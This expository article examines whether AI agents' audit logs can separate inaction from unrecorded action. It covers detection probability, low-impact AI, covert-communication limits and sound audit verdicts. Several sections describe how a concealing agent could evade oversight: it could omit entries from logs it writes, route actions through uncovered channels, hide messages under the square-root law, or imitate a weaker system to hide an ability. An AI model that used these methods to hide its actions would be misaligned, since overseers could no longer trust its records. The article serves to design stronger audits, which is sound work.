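# Audit channels that distinguish inaction from unrecorded action

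## What does an empty record show?

An audit channel is any route by which evidence of an AI system's actions reaches an observer. Examples include logs, sensors, inspections and the records of whoever received a message. People depend on these channels most with AI agents, which are language models connected to tools for sending email, editing files or running programs. Agents often work for hours with nobody watching, and the owner reads the log afterwards. If the log shows nothing of interest, the owner can't tell from it whether the agent was idle or its actions went unrecorded, because both can leave the same log.

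Suppose a law firm has a document agent that can read a folder of case files and send email. Zhao (2026) works through a similar example with invented records in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. The agent runs over a weekend, and on Monday its log contains only a start-up message and hourly mailbox checks. The owner asks whether the agent did anything.

Several things could have happened over the weekend to produce that log. The agent may have done nothing, or it may have acted without any component recording it. A person or program may have deleted the entry later, or the file that held it may have been lost, for example in a disk failure. The entry may also still be there, and the owner scrolled past it.

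Unmodified software can leave actions out of its records. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the records of coding agents with their own separate ledger. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running such agents, saved records that lacked some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. Typically, the model sent several calls in one reply, and SWE-agent refused the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the refusal, though every line it did save was true. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

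An audit entry can also exist but lack the detail needed to answer the question. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, had this gap until August 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes it as file access that reportedly left no audit entry. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) explains more exactly that Copilot could use a file's contents in an answer while the audit event omitted the file's name, so a search of the log for that file would have found nothing. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has separate measures for missing entries and incomplete ones. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity is the share of required details recorded for each one.

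### What the owner is asking

The Monday question is too vague to answer as it stands. An *action* (or "intervention") is something the system does that changes, or is meant to change, something outside it. Sending an email counts, even if the mail server rejects it. Reading a file is not an action, because it leaves the file unchanged, but passing its contents to somebody is. *Non-action* means that the system took no action of a particular kind during a particular period. The owner has to specify both, such as external emails between Friday evening and Monday morning, because an agent that sent no emails may still have renamed forty files.

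An action's *external signature* is the difference it makes to what an outside observer can measure. For an email, this includes the message in the recipient's inbox, a delivery entry at the firm's mail gateway (the server that outgoing mail passes through) and a little network traffic. Creating and then deleting a file may leave a much smaller signature.

Every record has a *writer*, the party or component that creates it. For agents, the writer is usually the *harness*, the software that runs the agent, passes on its tool calls and logs them. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer in all of them. Language models read the source code, and two of them from different vendors agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts; one of them gave partial credit on the sixteenth. By contrast, a mail gateway run by another team keeps an *independent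 record*, one whose writer is outside the control of the system and of the team that runs it.

A record's integrity is easy to confuse with its completeness. A record has *integrity* if nobody has changed its entries since they were written, and *completeness* if every event of the relevant kind got an entry. In Zhao's example, the agent's log passes its integrity checks and lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route its log does not cover, the log may have lost an entry, or somebody at the firm may have been using the same account. Zhao leaves the question open until another record identifies the sender. Without the gateway's record, the owner would have seen three authentic entries and had no reason to look for a fourth email.

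Lost records call for the same restraint. Elsewhere in the example, an hour of approval records disappears in a storage migration, and one email from that hour has no matching approval in the surviving records. Zhao does not count this as a breach of the firm's rule, since the approval may well have existed, and would have the auditor report the lost hour as a failure of record-keeping. According to *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (2026), engineers in conventional operations often treat a missing log line as a loss of visibility, but with an agent, the same gap can leave the operator without the records needed to justify what the agent did or to recover from it.

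Even a complete log of actions can at best establish that the agent did not act. It does not record the decision behind the inaction. Suppose that on Saturday the agent read a message warning that an invoice was forged, and did not pass it on. It may have withheld the warning on purpose, which would be a choice with real consequences, or it may have mistaken the warning for spam. The owner would find the same log in either case.

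Developers could log when an agent enters and leaves each phase of a run, as well as its actions. Nian and colleagues suggest such explicit markers because their measure of how much of a run the record covers cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that occurred unrecorded. They treat this as an open measurement problem. For the forged invoice, a marker might show that the agent reached the point of deciding whether to forward the message, but not why it kept quiet.

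### How far silence should move the owner

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) argues that in ordinary cases, contrary to the familiar saying, absence of evidence is evidence of absence. If a bear's visit makes tracks in the snow more likely, then looking and finding no tracks makes a visit less likely. The argument requires that the observer was not already certain, actually looked, and took account of everything else they knew. The last condition matters in Stephens's example of a friend staying at the cabin who likes to cover up bear tracks. The snow is then equally smooth whether or not a bear came by, so its smoothness is not evidence either way.

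That argument settles the direction in which silence should move the owner, and leaves the amount open. For the amount, three numbers are needed:

- $p$, the probability of an action before anyone looked at the log;
- $d$, the *detection probability*, which is the chance that an audit reveals an action, given that the action took place;
- $f$, the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that the audit reports an action when there was none.

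An audit can come back silent in two ways. Either the agent acted and the audit missed it, which has probability $p(1-d)$, or the agent did not act and the audit raised no false alarm, which has probability $(1-p)(1-f)$. The probability of an action after silence is the first quantity as a share of the two together:

$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose the owner initially puts the probability that the action happened at 5%, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would catch nine such actions in ten, an empty record lowers the probability to about 0.5%. If it would catch two in ten, the probability falls to about 4%. If it could not have caught the action at all, the probability stays at 5%. The result also depends on the starting probability, as the right-hand column shows for an owner who already had reason for suspicion.

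| Detection probability $d$ | After silence, from 5% | After silence, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 44% |
| 0 | 5% | 50% |

The formula also covers the case of Stephens's friend. Whenever $d$ equals $f$, the audit is equally likely to record nothing whether or not an action occurred, and the fraction reduces to $p$.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to tying the value of absent evidence to how strongly one expected to find some. Researchers in the sciences of the deep past rarely expect to find a given trace, yet they still appeal to its absence. Brewer defends the practice because it gives them a scaffold for investigating auxiliary hypotheses. This doesn't overturn the arithmetic, but it suggests that an owner with a low $d$ could treat an empty log as a reason to check auxiliary hypotheses, such as whether the logger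 was running and whether its disk was full.

When the auditor is a fallible reader, false alarms matter as well as missed alterations. Dai and colleagues changed one item, with some care, in each of 115 agent records and asked readers whether each record was altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview flagged 85% and 42%, and human annotators, by majority of three, flagged 37% and 10%. If one record in twenty is altered, the chance that a record judged clean has been altered is about 2.7% with Claude Sonnet 5, 1.3% with Gemini and 3.6% with the human panel. Gemini's clean verdicts are the most reliable, but only because it flags so many records. When it does flag one, the chance of an alteration is still only about 10%, against 34% for Claude Sonnet 5.

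### What goes into the detection probability

For an audit to reveal an action, some writer has to record it, the record has to survive until the audit, and the reader has to notice it. So $d$ is the product of three probabilities, each conditional on the previous step succeeding. If they are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, the product is about 0.51, and an audit that reveals nothing lowers the owner's estimate of the probability that the action occurred from 5% to about 2.5%.

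That is a poor result for a log that captures 95% of actions, and it is mostly because the owner misses entries. Of every 100 actions, 5 are never logged, 9 or 10 are logged but later lost, and about 34 remain in the log but the owner overlooks them. Perfect recording would lower the 2.5% only to 2.4%. Raising the share of surviving entries that the owner notices from 0.6 to 0.95 would lower it to about 1%.

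The chance that a reader will notice an important entry is also easy to overestimate. People miss a larger share of the things they look for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In one experiment modelled on airport baggage screening, the error rate was 7% when half of the images contained a target and 30% when fewer than one in a hundred did. An owner who does well in a drill full of planted entries may therefore do much worse on a real log with only one entry that matters.

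The search for Air France Flight 447, which disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, is a well-documented case of this kind of multiplication going wrong. Two ships listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on the aircraft's two flight recorders and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, later calculated how much weight to give that silence. They put the chance of hearing a working beacon within range at 0.9 and the chance that a beacon had survived the crash at 0.8. If the two beacons were close enough together to survive or fail together, the chance of detection was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If they failed independently, it was 0.92. The analysts weighted the first possibility three times as heavily as the second, which gave 0.77, so they multiplied the probability of each location the ships had covered by 0.23, before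 rescaling.

Searchers found the wreck in the covered area in April 2011, after one week of a new search guided by the analysis. One recovered beacon gave no signal even on a fully charged battery, and Stone and colleagues conclude that both had probably failed. If both beacons were dead, the true detection probability was zero however good the sensors were, and a month of careful listening gave no information about where the aircraft was. The analysts had doubted the beacons and had drawn a second map that assumed they were dead. The wreck was in a high-probability area of that map.

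### Actions the system chose to hide

The 0.8 for beacon survival came from earlier crashes. Similarly, an auditor estimates the figures for an agent's log from ordinary actions. The auditor takes actions known to have happened, or plants some, and counts how many appear in the log. The result is an average over those actions, so it applies to the weekend in question only if whatever the agent did that weekend was like them.

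A system that is trying to hide an action breaks that assumption, because it has some choice over what it does, when, and by which route, and it would choose whatever the audit covers worst. Unlike the beacons' accidental failures, this one would be deliberate. Because $d$ is the product of the three chances, the system only needs to make one of them small. If it can keep the action out of the record, $d$ is close to zero, however carefully the record is stored and read and however well the audit scored on ordinary actions.

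Dai and colleagues found some evidence that a reader can do little at that point. They made a harness leave one of the model's replies out of its record in 14 runs, and asked two model readers whether each record was faithful. The readers called 7 and 8 of the 14 unfaithful. They also called 5 of 13 and 11 of 14 honest records from the same harness unfaithful, so their verdicts did not separate the two groups. When the harness instead added a sentence the model had never produced, the readers flagged 14 and 11 of 14. The samples are small, and the researchers, not an agent, chose the omissions. Still, the contrast makes sense, since an invented sentence gives a reader something to doubt that an omission lacks.

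An owner who cannot rule out concealment can include its probability in the calculation. Stone and colleagues did something similar for the first days of the surface search, when it seemed odd that nobody had spotted debris. They allowed a 0.7 probability that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. Suppose the agent would hide one action in ten so well that the audit cannot find it, and the audit catches 90% of the rest. The overall $d$ is then 0.81, and an empty record lowers the owner's probability that the agent acted from 5% to 1%, rather than to the 0.5% calculated without allowing for concealment.

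The make-up of that 1% is more worrying than its size. Hidden actions accounted for a tenth of the risk before the audit and account for slightly more than half of it afterwards. If the audit caught 99% of ordinary actions, the total risk would fall to just under 0.6%, and hidden actions would make up more than nine-tenths of it. Better detection of ordinary actions cannot bring the risk below about 0.5%. Reducing it further requires evidence that the system did not help write. Zhao proves, under an explicit model, that an auditor who reads only the audited party's own records can never soundly certify that no violation occurred.

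## When does an action leave no detectable outward trace?

An action leaves no detectable trace if everything an observer could measure afterwards would have been just as likely without it. This is the worst case for an auditor, but Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) proposed it as a goal for AI design in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They wanted to keep a powerful AI harmless without listing every possible harm in advance. One of their suggestions was to require that nobody could later tell whether the AI had ever run.

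Their example is a person who may have lived in nineteenth-century London and of whom no record survives. Suppose a historian has a partial description of this person and all the evidence available today, but still can't tell whether the person existed. Then the person's effect on the world was probably very small, because whatever they did can no longer be distinguished from noise.

### Undetectability as low impact

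To turn this into a rule, Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI the utility function

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ scores performance on the task, $R$ is a penalty for impact, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty. Impact has to be measured against something, and they chose a world in which the AI never starts. They imagine a start signal that crosses an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. If $X$ is the event that the signal gets through, then $\neg X$ is an ordinary physical possibility that the AI can reason about. The AI leaves no detectable trace if

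$$P(g \mid X, b) = P(g \mid \neg X, b)$$

for every event $g$ in some slice of the future, perhaps fifty years on, where $b$ is background information from before the signal. The penalty $R$ is the size of the gap between the two sides, as the AI estimates it.

Any action moves some particles, and the disturbance spreads, so a rule against changing anything would forbid every action. A rule against detectable change permits effects that can't be distinguished from noise. An AI that reorganised the world for its own purposes would leave evidence nearly everywhere, so this rule would penalise it.

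Armstrong and Levinstein doubted this version because its probabilities belong to an idealised observer with unlimited computing power and access to the whole slice, who might always detect the AI, however little it did. They instead give the observer a random sample of the data and ask how large the sample must be before the expected ratio between the two probabilities exceeds ten, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The required sample would be tiny for an AI that took over the world and very large for one that did almost nothing, so a penalty based on sample size would have to fall as the required sample grows.

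The observer is imaginary because, as Armstrong wrote in an earlier post, *Reduced impact AI*, a capable AI might hide its effects from human examiners, or there might be no humans left to examine anything. The observer is therefore a hypothetical smarter version of the AI, and the AI itself estimates what that observer would find. This should make an auditor uneasy, since the audited system is calculating its own detectability. Armstrong and Levinstein list as unresolved the related problem that the AI might modify the component that calculates the probabilities.

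A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* objected that the AI could run amok for 49 years, then spend the year before the examination putting everything back. The reply was that it would also have to replace the light that had already left the area, and that finer data about distant regions would make such a clean-up almost impossible to hide. That works for a hypothetical examiner who can measure the light, but an owner who reads one log has much less evidence.

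### An agent penalised for being noticed

Being noticed counts as impact under this definition. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that people might report and discuss the mere fact that the AI had acted, which could affect later AI development or economic policy. There may then be no setting of $\mu$ at which the AI does something useful and still has a low impact.

An audit record has the same effect on a smaller scale. It is a lasting difference between the world where the agent ran and the world where it did not, and it exists so that somebody will read it and respond. If two plans achieve the same result and only one leaves a log entry, the penalty is lower for the one that doesn't.

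Parts of the original proposal conflict directly with auditing. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest putting the AI in a sealed box, mainly so that people can't see whether it is active. One of their measures of impact compares the two worlds on millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. This measure has to leave out the AI's own electricity consumption, which is too closely tied to whether the AI is on, but an auditor would want to check that consumption first.

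Whether an action can be detected also depends on how well people keep records. *Reduced impact AI* gives the example of an AI with a constant stream of paperclips passing through its room. If the AI adds a few, probably nobody will notice, especially if the people outside count carelessly. By this standard, the same extra paperclips have a lower impact when the records are worse.

The obvious remedy is to exempt the record from the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein do this for the AI's useful output, a message $O$. They compare $P(g \mid X, b, O)$ with $P(g \mid \neg X, b, O)$, imagining in the second case that a random process produced the same message. The message's effects then count equally on both sides, so the penalty covers only other effects. Replacing $O$ with an audit log would remove the agent's reason to avoid the log. *Reduced impact AI* comes close to this by suggesting that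 a camera feed of the AI at work be added to the exempt channel, though it warns that filming the AI isn't safe. Neither work discusses audit logs as such, so the claim that an audit record needs an exemption is a fairly direct inference from their proposals.

An exemption removes a reason for the agent to avoid the log but gives it no reason to log truthfully, and Armstrong and Levinstein warn that an exempt message can still be very dangerous. The exemption also covers only the records it explicitly names. If the law firm exempted the harness's log but forgot the mail gateway, the agent would still do better by avoiding the gateway.

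Exempting everything that follows from the task would go too far in the other direction. *low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article on the idea, uses the example of an AI told to paint all cars pink. People should be able to notice the new colour, and the AI should not obscure their vision to prevent this. But if every consequence of the paint is exempt, the AI would be allowed to use a paint made of self-replicating machines. The article also suggests a more modest use for an impact measure, ranking the large effects of a plan for human operators to review, which would help bring significant actions to the auditor's attention.

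### What counts as doing nothing

Researchers who try to stop AI agents from causing side effects need a similar comparison. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step, in proportion to how far the world is from a baseline state. One such baseline, the *inaction baseline*, is the state the world would have reached if the agent had taken a null action at every step. They define the null action, or "noop", as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

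The null-action baseline compares the agent's records with those of a deployed agent that does nothing, rather than with a world in which the agent never started. A deployed agent that does nothing all weekend still writes a start-up message, checks the mailbox and uses some power. The null-action baseline fits the audit better because the auditor is asking whether the weekend's records differ from those of an idle deployed agent.

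An observer who compares only the final state with the inaction baseline can still mistake action for inaction. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated world in which a vase moves along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation, and the agent keeps incurring a penalty for it. With five of the eight versions of the penalty they tried, the agent learned to take the vase off, collect the reward and put it back on the belt. The vase then broke, just as it would have if the agent had done nothing.

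Krakovna and colleagues avoided this offsetting behaviour with a *stepwise* baseline, which compares the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing at its latest step. They also simulate both states forward to catch later effects, such as a vase breaking after somebody puts it on the belt. None of the penalties produced offsetting with this baseline. The experiments used a perfect simulator, which auditors of real agents don't have, to work out what doing nothing at each step would have led to. An auditor can at least get records made during the run, while the vase was off the belt.

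Even a well-defined null action may cause serious harm. An agent driving on a winding road will crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that the stepwise penalty would then not count coffee that the agent spilled in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. *Low impact* describes two AIs that share a task, each ready to take over if the other stops. Each can reason that it has almost no impact because the outcome would be nearly the same without it, but together they have a large impact. An audit that only compares the outcome with the baseline could miss both AIs, although ordinary logs would show them at work.

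### How small a difference can a test detect?

Suppose the observer has chosen a baseline and collected a set of readings. Let $P_0$ be the probability distribution of those readings when the system is idle, and $P_1$ their distribution when it has acted. A test is a rule specifying which sets of readings raise an alarm. Its false-alarm rate $f$ is the probability of an alarm under $P_0$, and its detection probability $d$ is the probability of an alarm under $P_1$.

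The largest difference between the probabilities that $P_0$ and $P_1$ give to the same set of outcomes is called the *total variation distance*, $V$. For any test, $d - f$ is one such difference, so it can't exceed $V$. The two error rates are $f$ and $1 - d$, and therefore

$$f + (1 - d) \ge 1 - V$$

The best test reaches this limit by raising an alarm whenever the readings are more likely under $P_1$. If $V$ is zero, every test has $d = f$, so the absence of an alarm is no evidence either way.

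Total variation is awkward to calculate for many readings together, so statisticians often bound it with the *relative entropy* $D$. This is the average, over readings from an idle system, of the logarithm of how much more likely the reading is under $P_0$ than under $P_1$. A result known as Pinsker's inequality gives

$$V \le \sqrt{D/2}$$

and for independent readings with the same distribution, $n$ readings have $n$ times the relative entropy of one. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, use these facts to study hidden radio transmissions, but they apply to any sensor.

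If a sensor has normally distributed noise and an action shifts its average reading by 1% of the noise's standard deviation, the relative entropy of one reading is $0.01^2/2 = 0.00005$. For 100 readings it is 0.005, so $V$ is at most $\sqrt{0.0025} = 0.05$, and the error rates of any test sum to at least 0.95. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate could detect about 6% of such actions, compared with 5% if it raised alarms at random.

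With 40,000 readings the relative entropy is 2 and the inequality gives only $V \le 1$, which is true of any two distributions, so a direct calculation is more useful. Averaging 40,000 readings cuts the noise by a factor of 200, which makes the same shift two standard deviations of the average. A test with an alarm threshold of 1.645 standard deviations has a 5% false-alarm rate and detects about 64% of the actions. The last column of the table applies the formula for silence to an owner who starts at 5%.

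| Readings | Least possible sum of errors, by the inequality | Detected, at 5% false alarms | Probability of an action after silence, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 6% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 26% | 3.9% |
| 40,000 | 0 | 64% | 2.0% |
| 90,000 | 0 | 91% | 0.5% |

At one reading per second, 100 readings take less than two minutes and 40,000 take about eleven hours. The improvement requires the action to last the full eleven hours. An action that lasts 100 seconds shifts only 100 readings. The other 39,900 have the same distribution whether or not the system acted, so they don't help detect it.

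The calculation also assumes that the observer knows the idle average exactly. If the sensor can drift by 1% of its noise, a drift and an action may produce the same readings, and collecting more readings will not distinguish them. With a real sensor, such as a power meter, somebody would first have to measure the idle average and keep checking that it hasn't changed.

### The square-root law

Covert communication is the study of how to hide a message's existence as well as its content. In the standard setting, Alice sends to Bob while a warden, Willie, tries to tell whether she is sending anything. Each use of the channel gives Willie one noisy reading. His false-alarm rate is $f$, and his rate of missed transmissions is $1-d$.

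Bash and colleagues proved that if the channels to Bob and Willie both add Gaussian noise of constant, non-zero power, Alice and Bob share a sufficiently long secret, and Alice knows some positive lower bound on Willie's noise, then for any $\epsilon > 0$, she can reliably send on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ bits in $n$ uses of the channel while the sum of Willie's error rates stays at or above $1 - \epsilon$. If she tries to send more than that order, then as $n$ grows, either Willie detects her with an arbitrarily small chance of error or Bob can't decode the message reliably, however long their secret is. Without the lower bound on Willie's noise, the theorem guarantees only amounts that grow more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$.

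The sensor example suggests where the square root comes from. More readings make a fixed shift easier to detect, so the shift in each reading must be smaller to keep the relative entropy at 0.005. With 100 readings, each can shift by 1% of the noise, but with 10,000, each can shift by only 0.1%. The total shift therefore grows tenfold when the number of readings grows a hundredfold.

According to *First- and Second-Order Bounds for Covert Communication Over AWGN Channels* (2023), the square-root law is a central result in covert communication, and researchers have extended it to settings such as fading channels and multi-antenna systems. Work on it continues, for instance in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026).

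The square-root limit applies when the warden knows how his readings are distributed when nothing is sent. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) cites proofs that if he is unsure of his own noise level, the hidden message can grow in proportion to $n$. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) shows that, for channels with a finite set of symbols, the square-root scaling holds if no mixture of the other symbols produces the same distribution of outputs as the "off" symbol. If some mixture does, activity can look exactly like inactivity, $V$ is zero, and more readings don't help the warden detect it.

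The law offers limited reassurance about an AI agent, because it limits the volume of hidden communication but is little help in determining whether a single message got through. The number of hidden bits per use falls towards zero as uses increase, but the total keeps growing. A trillion uses allow on the order of a million bits, and one short instruction to an accomplice needs far fewer.

Bash and colleagues note that covert communication of this kind is impossible if the warden's channel has no noise. An auditor can come close to that condition with a mail gateway that records every message exactly. No noise would hide an email sent through the gateway, but the agent may have other routes.

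### Exact imitation

Under the square-root law, there is still some difference for a patient warden to find. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, preprint, October 2026) studies observers who can't distinguish certain things at all. It describes every observer by a *partition*, which sorts all possible inputs into groups whose members the observer can't tell apart. The observer must reach the same conclusions for every input in a group. One observer is at least as sharp as another if it distinguishes every pair of inputs that the other does.

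The most important corollary for auditing is that if a system $B$ is at least as sharp as another system $C$, then $B$ can reproduce $C$'s behaviour exactly, and no evaluator who reads only behaviour can then tell them apart, however sharp the evaluator is. This is because $B$ can detect every distinction that $C$ responds to, so it can give $C$'s reply to every input, leaving the evaluator with identical evidence. If the imitation is inexact, an evaluator can expose the difference only on an input where it perceives the two replies as different.

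Mahran works through a small case with twenty inputs. Each is a solution to a problem, with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. A judge who reads only the final answers can't tell whether an examinee has noticed the reasoning. Adding a second judge who reads the reasoning lets a cooperative examinee prove that it notices flaws. An examinee who conceals this ability now fails on every flawed solution, but so does one who lacks it, so even together the judges can't tell them apart.

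Mahran's result depends heavily on its assumptions. He assumes that each reply depends only on the current input as the system perceives it, with no memory of earlier inputs, and he treats any random seed as part of the input. The model therefore excludes agents that keep notes during a long run. He also assumes that distinctions are exact, whereas real perception is noisy and graded. The corollary shows that a perfect imitation exists, but not that a given system could work it out or would know its target well enough to try. Even with those limits, the result counts against the common hope that harder tests of the same behaviour will eventually expose a perfect imitator.

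The corollary is about hiding an ability in a test, which is slightly different from hiding an action. A system that acts can pass for idle only if the action falls outside what the evaluator observes, or if the system can falsify the channel that would have shown it.

### What another channel adds

Mahran shows that adding a monitor increases what a group of monitors can distinguish only if it separates two situations that none of the existing monitors separates. Mahran also shows that a system that controls one channel can make the evaluator mistake one situation for another exactly when that channel would have distinguished them and every other channel gives the same reading for both. The second result assumes that the evaluator checks the channels against one another and that the system doesn't disturb the channels outside its control.

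In the law firm, suppose the agent can write whatever it likes in its own log and wants to appear idle.

| What the agent did | Log the agent writes | Mail gateway | File server's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Sent an email through the gateway | Nothing | One message | Nothing |
| Renamed a file | Nothing | Nothing | One renaming |

The owner can detect the email if someone compares the agent's log with the gateway's record. Those two sources look the same whether the agent renamed a file or did nothing. Copying the log or reading it more carefully would not reveal the rename, but checking the file server's record would, because that record changes when a file is renamed.

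The statistical version of this rule allows for noise. The relative entropy of two channels together is that of the first plus whatever the second adds once the observer knows the first. A copy of a log adds zero, but a second power meter with independent noise can add as much as the first, because averaging the two readings reduces the noise. Mahran's theory doesn't include this gain because its observers have no noise. Adding power meters still can't reveal an action that doesn't affect power draw.

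When a system writes a channel itself, it controls how much evidence the channel adds. If it knows what entries an idle system would produce alongside the other records, it can write those entries, and the channel then adds no evidence about whether it acted. A model's explanation of its own reasoning has this weakness when the model writes it into a text stream it already controls. Mahran recommends adding a log that the model can't write to, or a probe of its internal activity, to the extent that the model can't shape what the probe reads.

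## What evidence supports the claim that nothing happened?

If an owner says that the agent did nothing over the weekend, somebody else may later want to check. Zhao sets out what such a check requires and proves that some kinds of record can never be enough. Zhao considers only when records can establish a claim with certainty, so the argument doesn't use probabilities.

### Fixing the claim in advance

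The firm in Zhao's example states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check that sentence as it stands, because it leaves open which emails count, over what period, and where the evidence of approval would be. Zhao calls a claim *auditable* when it fixes four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, including its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
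- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the decision rule, which specifies the verdict for each thing the records might show.

The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. This policy requires a *grant*, a permission from the firm's authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. The relevant records are the agent's own log, the server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. The rewritten claim is narrower than the original sentence. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient at once.

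A claim of inaction is a special case of the same form, in which the policy allows no actions of the relevant kind, for example no external emails between Friday evening and Monday morning. Any such email would break the policy, so the auditor only has to find out whether the agent sent one and doesn't need the grant log.

Zhao adapts this structure from the assurance standard ISAE 3000, under which a practitioner asks whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence is obtainable before accepting an engagement. Settling the list of records early also helps when one of them is missing. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for recording groups of agents in which the deployer publishes a signed list of the recorded channels and the known unrecorded ones before the system runs. An investigator could then tell whether a record had gone missing or nobody had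 arranged to collect it.

### Three possible verdicts

Zhao's rule for the March claim allows three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that an action it covers broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action it covers, and all of those actions met the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor must name the missing record. An absence, such as a missing grant, can count as a breach only if the log that should hold the grant is complete for the relevant period.

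The third verdict has precedents in older work on log auditing. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) gives each basic statement about a system the value true, false or unknown, because logs may be incomplete. An auditor limited to "true" and "false" would have to guess when the log lacks the relevant information. The kinds of incompleteness the paper lists include a log that doesn't record that some relevant past state existed.

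Even a log that records every action can't settle a claim if its entries lack the details the claim depends on. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, no number of other entries can determine whether the policy was followed. For example, a log that lists every email without its recipient can't show whether any were sent outside the firm.

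Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, makes a similar argument about the relations between events. In one scenario, an agent reads confidential documents about a deal, and a second agent sends messages to a trading desk. Both have permission. The firm wants to establish that no information passed from the documents to the desk, which is a claim that something did not happen. A full list of reads and sends can't establish this without a record of where each message's contents came from. Janssen has designed an experiment with expert panels to test this but has not reported results.

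### What the proofs assume

Zhao's proofs assume that the *audited party*, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one it did not take. The proofs also assume that an independent writer, such as the mail gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the audited party can't alter or forge that writer's records. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, Zhao assumes that the account's holder gave it.

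A *world* is a possible history of the period, including the records it left, that fits these assumptions. A rule for reaching verdicts is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

### Why an agent's own log can't clear it

Suppose two worlds would leave the same records, but the claim is true in only one of them. A rule that uses only the records must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong in one of the worlds, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". Zhao calls this the same-records lemma.

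Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log for the weekend, and it lists no emails. In one world the agent sent none, and in another it sent one and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both, so the lemma applies. The same argument covers any claim of the kind Zhao considers, because any world where the claim is true can be changed by adding an action that breaks the policy and that the audited party omits. The general result, called the coverage corollary, is that a sound rule never returns "supported" if every world could gain a violating action with no change to the independent records.

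Signing the log doesn't change this. A signature covers only the entries in the log, so it verifies whether nothing happened or an action went unrecorded. The same is true of a hash chain, which links each entry to the one before it so that later edits show, and of a checkpoint of the log held by an outside party. All three can show that nobody later changed the entries, but not whether an action was left out. Dai and colleagues found that a harness's own hash chain verified on all 28 records that they had made the harness falsify.

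The same objection applies to approvals. If the agent's log is the only evidence that a person approved an action, the records could be the same even if no one had approved it.

### Why one email is enough to refute the claim

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. Suppose the records show an email that the March claim covers, and the grant log is complete for the relevant period but contains no grant for that email. Independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents no actions, so the email was sent in every world that fits these records. A complete log would contain any grant that existed, so no grant existed in any of those worlds. The claim is false in all of them, and the correct verdict is "contradicted".

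The proof is even shorter for a claim of inaction, because there is no grant to look for. A single entry showing that the agent sent an external email over the weekend refutes the claim that it sent none, even if the entry is in the agent's own log and half of the other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs records that would have shown any such email. The table applies Zhao's rule to this claim.

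| What the auditor reads | If it shows an email from the agent | If it shows none |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's log only | Contradicted | Undecidable |
| A gateway log, when email could also leave by another route | Contradicted | Undecidable |
| A complete gateway log, when email has no other route | Contradicted | Supported |

The agent's log can therefore provide evidence against the agent, but it can't show that the agent did nothing. Only the bottom row of the table supports a positive finding that nothing happened, and that finding depends as much on the lack of other routes as on the log.

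### The March emails

Zhao follows the March claim through five states of the evidence, labelled A to E. The records are invented for teaching and no agent ran, so the case doesn't measure how well the method works. Zhao outlines but has not run a test that would plant known violations, delete some of the records, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict.

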